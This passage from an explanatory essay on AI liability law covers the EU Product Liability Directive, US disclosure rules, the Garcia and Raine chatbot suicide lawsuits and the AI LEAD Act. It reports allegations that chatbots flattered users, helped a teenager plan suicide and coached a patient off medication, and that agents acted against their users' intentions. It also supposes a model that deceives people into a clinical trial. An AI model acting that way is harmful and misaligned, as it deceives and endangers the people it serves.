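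- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, a victim who would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to her injury, even with the disclosed evidence, has to show only that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to qualify. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

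The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. It leaves out discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim for their own damage, so a hospital could not recover its costs. Someone who lost her savings to a phishing agent would probably recover nothing under it, but she could still sue under her country's ordinary fault rules. MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*, citing a study by the European Parliament's researchers, reports that the withdrawn proposal would have helped with many of these harms.

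For large accidents, the new directive's most important change may be that it forbids countries to cap a producer's liability. The 1985 law let them limit what a producer owed for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, as long as the limit was at least 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). Under the new directive, a company's liability for a disaster is limited only by what it can pay. The directive does not require insurance, but it allows countries to set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without taxpayers' money.

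The directive also covers slightly more than Weil expects American products liability to cover, because a company that builds a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer. But the product must go on the market or into commercial use in the EU. A model that a lab uses only in its California offices would probably fall outside the directive, even if the model hurt someone in Europe.

### The patient's claim under each set of rules

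Under the withdrawn directive, the patient could have asked a court for the small firm's records before suing, because her drip software would probably have counted as high-risk. She might not have been able to get the lab's records this way, because the 2022 text allowed such orders against the provider and the user of the high-risk system, and the lab supplied only a general-purpose model. If the firm's records showed that it had never tested the update for accuracy, she would have had to prove that this broke the AI Act's accuracy requirement and that the overdose damaged her heart. The court would then have presumed that the missing test led to the wrong dose.

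Under the Product Liability Directive, she can sue the firm for a defective product and the lab for a defective component. The hospital's drip records should show a dose a thousand times too high, which looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes that the firm's product was defective. If heart damage is a typical result of overdosing on this drug, the court also presumes causation. To hold the lab liable, she also has to show that the model was defective and made the firm's product defective. The firm's logs of the model's answers would help, and if the lab refused to disclose its test results, the court would presume that the model was defective.

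| | Ordinary negligence | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to company records | Depends on the country, often limited | Court order, even before a suit, for high-risk systems | Court order after she has sued |
| Carelessness | She proves it | She proves it, unless the company defied a disclosure order | Irrelevant |
| Defect | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | She proves it, or the court presumes it |
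| Causation | She proves every step | Court presumes that the carelessness led to the wrong dose; she proves that the dose hurt her | Court presumes it if her injury is typical of the defect |

The lab could still defend itself by showing that the firm's design caused the error, for example because the firm sent doses to the model without units. It could not argue that the defect arose only after the original sale, because it controls the updates. It could, however, escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the model was not enough to discover the defect. This defense would fail for a misread unit, which a simple check would have found. But it might succeed for a model that deceived its users in a way no known test could detect, the kind of failure that led Weil to prefer strict liability. Member states can remove this defense for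 particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

If the lab has to pay, its contract with the firm cannot reduce what the patient receives. The lab may still be able to use the contract to recover the money from the firm, which the ARCH Act would forbid.

### Which countries are ready

A directive generally gives people rights against a company only after their country has written it into national law. At least four of the 27 member states had done this for the product liability directive by late November 2026. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive where things stand with member state transposition* listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and twelve countries, including Germany, as having draft laws. Germany published its act on October 27, and other countries with drafts may have finished since the list was compiled.

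Some countries were far behind. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as at an early stage in late October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a post on an Austrian business blog. An Austrian patient injured by the same software might therefore have to rely on the old law.

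Products already on the market before December 9, 2026 also stay under the 1985 rules, and the two systems will overlap for about ten years. The overlap matters less for AI models than for products that rarely change after sale, because a substantial change through an update counts as putting a new product on the market.

Germany went further than the directive required by also letting courts order third parties, such as suppliers and market regulators, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But third parties can withhold trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if they disclose nothing. The patient would therefore do better to sue the lab along with the firm than to seek evidence from the lab as a third party.

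### Disclosure in the United States

American victims already have better access to evidence through pre-trial discovery. Once a judge accepts that a complaint states a plausible claim, each side can demand documents relevant and proportionate to the case and question the other side's employees under oath. A patient suing the lab in California could ask its engineers why they skipped a test. A federal law also lets American courts order evidence for use in foreign lawsuits, so the German patient could try to get the lab's records that way. The Legal 500 reports that plaintiffs abroad increasingly use documents from American cases.

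Discovery has weaknesses too. It is expensive, and many cases settle on terms that keep the documents confidential, so the next victim has to start again. It also produces only records that exist. A US federal judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the company, but only if the company destroyed them to keep them out of the case.

Two state laws require some of those records. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. It penalizes false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, so a victim cannot sue a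 company merely for violating one.

She should still be able to use the published documents in an ordinary tort suit. If a lab promises in its framework to run a particular test before each release, and discovery shows that it skipped the test, she has good evidence of a breach. SB 53 lets a company black out trade secrets and security details, but the company must keep the unredacted version for five years, and a court could order it to produce that version. These laws probably help least with small injuries like the patient's, because they focus on catastrophes. They also give companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

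Kierans and colleagues would require much fuller records. Developers would write down the abilities and risks they expect from a model before training it. Outside auditors with access to the model's internals would check it during development. If the model showed an unexpected dangerous ability, the developer would pause, assess it and record why it chose to continue or stop. Each major release would come with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. An independent board could halt the work.

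They argue that existing negligence law already rewards such records. In 1932, an American court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't have one, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a jury could treat voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, as evidence of what a reasonable lab would do. That guidance suggests having a plan to stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk.

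Kierans and colleagues conclude that many labs without a public plan may already be breaching their duty of care. That is plausible, but a victim would still have to show that a plan would have prevented her injury. Kierans and colleagues also say that documentation protects careful companies, which is true mainly under negligence. Under strict liability, good records help a lab only if they show that its model was not the cause.

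Their evidence that documentation benefits developers comes from nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. It includes research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that well-documented governance could lower a nuclear operator's liability. None of it measures whether documentation reduces the cost of lawsuits for AI companies. They also propose capping damages for companies that pass a federal certification, which would make disclosure a condition of partial immunity.

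### Objections, and how well the replies work

The most common objection is that lawsuits would expose trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a lot from a lab's training records. The Product Liability Directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts restrict who sees the documents, hold parts of hearings in private and publish redacted transcripts. Germany has added a review by experts. These measures should protect most secrets, since a patient with a dosing claim needs the test results for one update, not the lab's training methods. They work less well if the experts who see the records have ties to rival labs.

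Security is a harder problem, because criminals could also learn to get around a model's safeguards from a record of how testers did it. In cybersecurity, developers usually get time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But Kierans and colleagues concede that developers cannot simply patch a dangerous ability that a model acquired in training, and may have to retrain it. Courts could keep such evidence secret for longer, but other labs and victims would then learn less from the case.

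Lawyers may also end up writing the documents. When a record can become evidence, a company has reason to write it for a jury or to route sensitive discussions through its lawyers. Schwarcz and Wolff describe companies doing this after data breaches. Kierans and colleagues want templates that require a lab to explain the trade-offs it made, and outside auditors to check the documents. Auditors could catch missing tests, but a template is unlikely to make anyone write down a doubt that might later cause the lab to lose a lawsuit.

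The most serious objection is that disclosure duties strengthen the incentive not to look for risks, because a lab that never looked has nothing to hand over. Ramakrishnan sees this incentive in liability generally. Kierans and colleagues warn about the same pattern using the example of Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Like van der Merwe and colleagues, they propose requiring labs to investigate risks.

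The Product Liability Directive reduces this incentive better than a disclosure rule added to negligence would. A lab cannot avoid liability by saying it did not know about a defect, because its defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. If the law required the product to keep logs and it did not, the court presumes a defect. That presumption applies only where a law requires logs, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until then, a patient would have to find that duty in another law or rely on the fallback for complex cases.

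## What lawsuits have delivered so far: the chatbot death cases

People injured by a chatbot often have evidence that the German patient lacked, because the app saves their conversations. After a relative died, several American families read the saved conversations and sued the company behind the chatbot. The first of these cases, Garcia v. Character Technologies, ended in a settlement. Raine v. OpenAI, the first against the maker of ChatGPT, has not reached trial.

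### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families in three other states. They did not publish the terms.

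Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, claiming strict product liability, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, became his closest confidant and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam misused the product and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

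Seven similar suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and lawyers for those plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle all eight. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request in February, adding four more cases and including the Raines' suit over their objection. The lawyers had estimated that the first eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, so sharing that work should save the families a lot of money. But the order suspended all arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient until the new judge took over. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

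| | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 28, 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Suit filed | October 22, 2024 | August 26, 2025 |
| Main ruling so far | May 21, 2025: most claims may proceed | February 3, 2026: joined with eleven other cases |
| Outcome | Settlement announced January 7, 2026 | None by December 1, 2026 |
| Time since the death | 22 months to the settlement | Nearly 20 months, with no trial |

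### Is a chatbot a product?

If ChatGPT is a service, strict products liability does not apply, and the families have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the role DuPont had in the jaw implant cases. But this was one trial judge's decision, made at a stage when courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. It does not bind California courts, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

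OpenAI says in its filings that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) doubts that courts will extend strict liability to language models, because they have usually treated software as a service. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts have disagreed about online platforms.

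The answer matters especially in California, where a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines rely on this test, which does not require them to describe a safer design. Weil considers that requirement, where it applies, the main obstacle to product claims over AI.

Another family has tried to meet that requirement. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks, but give less weight to the guidance against medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI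 could have made medication advice off-limits in the same way. If a court accepts this, the family will have shown a safer design using rules that OpenAI published voluntarily.

Four of the first eight suits also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Violating that law could count as negligence, but a court would have to decide who acted "deliberately" when a model produced the words. The Rhode Island bill's presumption about an AI system's mental state was meant to address a similar question.

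### Speech and Section 230

The defendants in Garcia argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, says she ruled that the output is not protected. The narrower reading is safer, since Conway left room to find on fuller evidence that the output is speech.

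Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. This defense looks weaker for a chatbot, because the model composes the answer itself. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in asking Conway to dismiss the case. The defense might still help a company whose chatbot merely repeated what a website said, and National Law Review lists it among the questions courts have yet to settle.

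Social media companies have already tested the Section 230 and First Amendment defenses before a jury. In June 2026, a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of what the posts said, so neither defense blocked the claim. Meta expects to win on appeal.

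The families suing OpenAI make a similar argument. They blame design choices such as a memory that stores personal details, a human-like manner and a tendency to flatter users. But design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because its flattery reaches users only through words, whereas an endless feed works the same way whatever the posts say.

The speech defense is probably strongest when a chatbot gives accurate information that a criminal then uses. OpenAI makes this argument, and also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

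### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their chatbots after families sued, but other pressures were building at the same time.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter filters for minors | Garcia sued that day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families had sued days earlier |
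| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines had sued in August; a Senate hearing and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry followed in September |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed a ban for minors the day before |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app | OpenAI had first tried to retire it in August 2025, before the Raines sued |

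The lawsuits plausibly caused the first two changes, and they probably led to the parental controls or at least sped them up, since OpenAI announced plans for the controls on the day the Raines sued. Even here, we can't separate the effect of the suits from that of the press coverage, because the coverage was about the suits.

The evidence that lawsuits caused the change is weaker for the biggest one, Character.AI's decision on minors. The company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators, and the proposed ban would have forced the same result. But a company facing several lawsuits has a reason not to credit them. The suits may also have worked indirectly, since Garcia campaigned for the California law, which lets injured users sue.

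The lawsuits explain little of what OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In April 2025, before anyone had sued the company over a death, it reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 that August, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. The suits may have made the final withdrawal easier to justify.

It is also unclear how well the changes worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI introduced the parental controls and two months after it removed GPT-4o from the app. His parents allege that 23 days before his death he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has tested their account. If it is right, the problem continued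 after the removal of GPT-4o, the model that most of the earlier suits blame.

### The case is slower than the product

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025, 15 months later, and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 13 months after that. Garcia settled without a verdict 22 months after the death. In Raine, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as OpenAI's flagship before the family filed its complaint. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the court has not decided whether GPT-4o was a product.

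If the first trial takes place in 2027 and an appeal takes two more years, a California appeals court would rule in 2029 on what the law required of a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and withdrew in 2026. By then, at its recent pace, OpenAI would have released at least two generations after GPT-6.

Capabilities are changing faster than those release dates suggest. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it has grown about 32-fold since Adam Raine died. The first precedent may therefore concern a chatbot that flattered its users, even though the greater danger by then comes from agents that break into computers on their own. Developers would still have to guess how the precedent applied to them.

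These cases should also be among the easier ones to litigate, since the victim is known and the conversations are saved. A claim over an untraceable cyberattack would presumably take longer.

### Deterrence before a verdict

Weil replies that companies act on what they expect to pay. Delay alone weakens their incentive to prevent harm, but not by much. Suppose a company will have to pay $10 million for a death, but not for four years. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, that is like paying $6.8 million today, so it keeps about two-thirds of its financial incentive to prevent the death.

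Doubt about the law weakens the incentive further. If the company also thinks there is only a 30% chance that courts will hold it liable, its expected cost drops to about $2 million. A legislature could remove much of that doubt without waiting for a trial. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, would do so by classifying AI systems as products.

The record partly supports Weil, because Character.AI and OpenAI both responded to being sued well before they knew whether they would lose. Character.AI made its first changes more than 14 months before it settled, and OpenAI launched parental controls before any judge had ruled on a claim that ChatGPT had killed someone.

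But the companies responded after the deaths. If expected liability worked as well as the theory says, it would have made them more careful before anyone died. The families allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable safety testing. If so, the prospect of lawsuits didn't make OpenAI careful enough in May 2024, when nobody had yet brought a wrongful death suit against an AI company. That prospect is much more real now, so the models released since 2025 are a fairer test of the theory, but the results will take years to emerge.

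Insurance should help here, because insurers can raise premiums as soon as suits arrive. But insurers now exclude generative AI from many business policies, so this is still mostly a proposal.

### When the victim is a stranger

Setzer and Raine were both customers, and in each case the family sued the company that ran the chatbot and could pay for one death. None of this would be true of a pandemic started by an anonymous user. The two cases are therefore weak evidence for or against tort law's ability to control catastrophic risks.

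Some later suits involve victims who never used the chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate federal suit over the same deaths while the California case continued. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a duty to warn depends on which dangers the company knew about, and that the danger to others may differ from the danger of self-harm. So a victory for the Raines would not settle what OpenAI owes to people like Adams.

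Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI knew about the shooter's violent conversations. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that they also allege public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OpenAI disputes this account. Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI argues this standard should not apply to it. If a court disagreed, people threatened by users would gain some protection, but OpenAI would have to monitor its users' conversations more closely.

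These cases are not moving any faster. In late November 2026, 19 months after the shooting, OpenAI was still asking a federal court to dismiss the Florida State suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to come forward. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, mainly alleging that the company had misled the public about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa's includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

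Some plaintiffs now want courts to act before a catastrophe. The eight states have asked for an order barring OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has a pending motion to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In November 2026, several nonprofits sued five leading developers to block further work on the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to the whole community.

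To grant such an order, a judge would have to decide how dangerous a model is before it has hurt anyone on that scale. Weil would leave that decision to developers and their insurers, and van der Merwe and colleagues would give it to an agency. A trial judge has less expertise than developers, insurers or an agency.

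## Left and right together in Congress: the AI LEAD Act

The families suing OpenAI still have to persuade a California judge that a chatbot is a product. Congress could settle that question for every court. On September 29, 2025, five weeks after the Raines sued, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Durbin, of Illinois, is the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a populist conservative who has long attacked large technology companies.

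The bill covers more than frontier AI. It applies to software that helps make predictions, recommendations or decisions by almost any computational method, so it would probably cover a tax calculator as well as ChatGPT. It has no size threshold and no minimum harm, and it counts financial loss, damaged reputation and emotional distress as well as physical injury. Someone who lost her savings to a phishing agent could sue under the bill, but probably not under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

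### Four routes, and the problem of the safer design

A victim could win in four ways. In each, she must also prove that the failure caused her harm.

| Route | What she has to prove | Can the developer win by showing it was careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system | Yes |
| Missing warning | The developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not warn of it adequately | Yes |
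| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific statement the developer made about it | No |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

On the first route, a plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the system was not reasonably safe without it. In the hospital accident, she could point to the model's pre-update version, which read the units correctly. If a system deceived people into joining a clinical trial, as in Weil's example, a plaintiff would probably lose, because nobody knows how to build a system that reliably avoids such deception.

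The requirement would also give labs a reason to keep up with each other's safety work. If one lab published a technique that stopped its chatbot from discussing suicide methods, a family suing another lab could cite that technique as the safer design.

The bill relaxes the alternative-design requirement in two ways. A plaintiff doesn't have to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The American Law Institute's guidance to judges applies the idea to dangerous products with little use, such as a toy gun that fires hard pellets. A companion app that urged children to hurt themselves might qualify, but a model that millions of people use for ordinary work almost certainly would not. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind.

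The fourth route may avoid the requirement. Its wording closely follows the American Law Institute's 1965 strict liability rule, whereas the alternative-design test comes from the Institute's 1998 guidance, which is closer to negligence. The bill combines the two but does not make clear whether a victim who claims a "defective condition" under the fourth route must also show that a safer design was possible. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists the four routes but does not resolve this. If courts did not require a safer design, the bill would remove what Weil considers the main obstacle to product claims over AI. Otherwise, victims of failures that nobody knows how to prevent would be little better off than now.

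### When the hospital pays instead

A deployer, meaning whoever puts the system to use, is usually not liable. It is liable as if it were the developer if it changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorized nor expected, or if its deliberate misuse of the system causes the harm. A hospital that only licensed dosing software could ask the court to dismiss the claims against it, as long as the developer was in court and able to pay.

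Suppose instead that the hospital controls its IV drips with a free model from a foreign lab that ignores American courts. The families could then collect from the hospital as if it had trained the model, and the hospital could try to recover the money from the lab. This remedy for the judgment-proof problem would give hospitals a reason to check whether a supplier could pay damages, but it would also make them wary of start-ups and models with published weights.

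The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. That would make them easier to sue, though plaintiffs who win might still be unable to collect any money.

The bill also voids terms in contracts with deployers or users that waive rights, close off a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. OpenAI could not rely on its terms of service to keep a case like the Raines' out of court. The provision conflicts with Ball's proposal to return to contracts and goes further than Weil would. A court would have to decide whether a liability cap negotiated with a hospital chain was unreasonable.

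### Who could sue, and how late

The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals could sue for damages or a court order. Companies may not be able to, because the clause on who may sue leaves them out, even though the bill's findings mention harm to businesses. If a rogue agent damaged a firm's servers, the firm would apparently need an attorney general to act for it or would have to use existing law.

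Successful plaintiffs could also recover their legal costs. A $50,000 claim that costs $200,000 to bring would otherwise lose money even if it succeeded, but under this rule suing makes financial sense if the victim's chance of winning is above 80%.

Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would start at 18, so someone hurt at 13 could sue until 22. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even over earlier injuries. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a Mondaq article by lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg, warns of "potential due process and fairness concerns". Covering earlier injuries also does nothing for deterrence, since a law passed years later cannot have made a lab more careful in 2024, but it would help families whose relatives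 have already died.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could keep stronger protections. Weil wants a similar savings clause in any new safety law. California plaintiffs might still prefer their state claims, because the test the Raines rely on does not require proof of a safer design. The bill would matter most where courts refuse to treat software as a product.

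BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee, the day it was introduced, as the last action. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined as cosponsors in March 2026, but PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a tracker page copied in late August, shows no votes. The bill expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Durbin, who did not run for reelection, will leave the Senate at the same time, so a new version would need another Democrat to lead it.

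### What defense lawyers dislike

Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who follows product liability, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written and criticizes it clause by clause. She objects to its findings for describing teenagers who died after "being exploited" by chatbots, when no court had yet held a company liable for such a death. She also points out that national product liability rules appear to be unprecedented, because states have always set them.

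Lanphear's criticism of the rule on inferring a defect is more technical. State courts usually let a jury infer a defect only if the victim first rules out other reasonable causes. Under the bill, the victim would have to show only that the other causes were not solely responsible. If a patient died after an AI system misread a unit and a nurse also made a mistake, the family could still use the inference. Lanphear adds that nobody knows what "ordinarily" goes wrong with a large model, because its behavior depends on its training data, its safeguards, the product around it and the prompt. She is probably right about a suicide after months of conversation, because despair has many causes, but a defect is easier to infer from a dose a thousand times too high.

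She calls the bill's treatment of safety rules biased. A system that broke an applicable safety law would automatically count as defective for the risks that law addresses, while obeying the law would be only evidence of safety. European courts only presume a defect when a product breaks a safety law. But treating compliance as evidence rather than proof of safety is ordinary tort law.

Victims cannot sue under California's SB 53. But if a federal court accepted it as a product safety law, a lab's violation could make its model defective under the AI LEAD Act, at least for catastrophic risks.

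Lanphear's strongest objection is to the kinds of harm the bill covers. It allows claims for the "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person", and she asks what that means and how anyone would prove it. Chatbots, advertising and recommendation systems all influence behavior, so courts would have to work out the limits case by case.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for conservative state legislators. Defense lawyers nonetheless see it as a plaintiffs' bill.

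### Why they signed

Durbin and Hawley had already worked together on a bill against online child sexual abuse material, and Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists twelve organizations that endorse the bill, several of them parents' groups. Durbin said that the companies put profit before users and that "Big Tech's time to police itself is over." Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

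Many of the endorsers cite social media as their reason for supporting the bill. Fairplay for Kids, which campaigns for children's safety online, said, "We must not repeat the same mistakes with AI." Encode AI, which had campaigned for SB 1047 and its rules on catastrophes, said that Americans "made a critical mistake at the outset of social media" by protecting companies with Section 230. Barnes & Thornburg thinks that classifying AI as a product would rule out a Section 230 defense, although the bill never mentions it.

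The American Association for Justice, whose trial-lawyer members would earn fees from the suits, wants victims to have their case heard "in front of a judge and jury". Tech Justice Law, which represented Megan Garcia, also endorsed the bill. So did the AI company Bria AI, arguing that the bill's greatest value lies in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" to clear standards for developers. That is a generous reading, since the bill sets few standards in advance and following them would not guarantee a defense.

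Hawley's support is some evidence for Weil's claim that people who disagree about the danger can back the same liability rule. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told a Senate hearing in September 2026 he did not know whether AI threatens humanity. He wanted to hold companies responsible instead of hearing "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". But the AI LEAD Act, like the ARCH Act, leaves out insurance and near-miss damages, so Hawley has not had to agree with anyone about how large the catastrophic risk is.

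Its provisions also serve the members of the coalition unequally.

| Harm | What the AI LEAD Act offers |
|---|---|
| A chatbot injures a teenager | A federal suit, with a presumption that the danger was not obvious to anyone under 18 |
| An AI agent steals a stranger's savings | A federal suit, but she has to prove carelessness or a defect |
| A model helps cause a million deaths | Suits against a company that cannot pay, with no insurance behind it |

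The AI LEAD Act gives the parents' groups most of what they want. It gives people who worry mainly about catastrophes a general rule that might make labs more careful, but nothing aimed at the largest risks. Hawley has tried to address those in a separate bill, which he introduced the same week with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before deployment, and would fine those that did not $1 million a day. Hawley therefore favors both approval and liability, as van der Merwe and colleagues do.

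Hostility to large companies can also divide the coalition. At the 2026 hearing, Hawley rejected the kind of exemption Weil had suggested for labs, saying, "No to the antitrust exemption." Someone who mainly fears an accident would see an agreement between rivals to wait six months as a safety measure, but Hawley sees it as collusion.

### Blackburn's larger bill

In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, its liability title offers the same four routes to liability as the AI LEAD Act and would also hold deployers liable for substantial changes or deliberate misuse. The draft goes further in its other titles.

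One title would place a duty of care on chatbot developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that a breach of this duty would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the law that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The duty would not protect other people whom a user harmed. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Repeal would end the argument over whether Section 230 protects chatbots, but its largest effect would be on social media and other sites that host what people post. Another title would make the Energy Department's testing program mandatory, as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would.

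Supporters of the draft cared about much more than injuries. An earlier outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, who runs a conservative legal group, as supporters. The package included audits for bias against conservatives and copyright rules that would require permission to train on protected works. In *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, also from her office, the Authors Guild welcomed the draft. Adding provisions can attract more groups, but each one also gives someone a reason to oppose the package.

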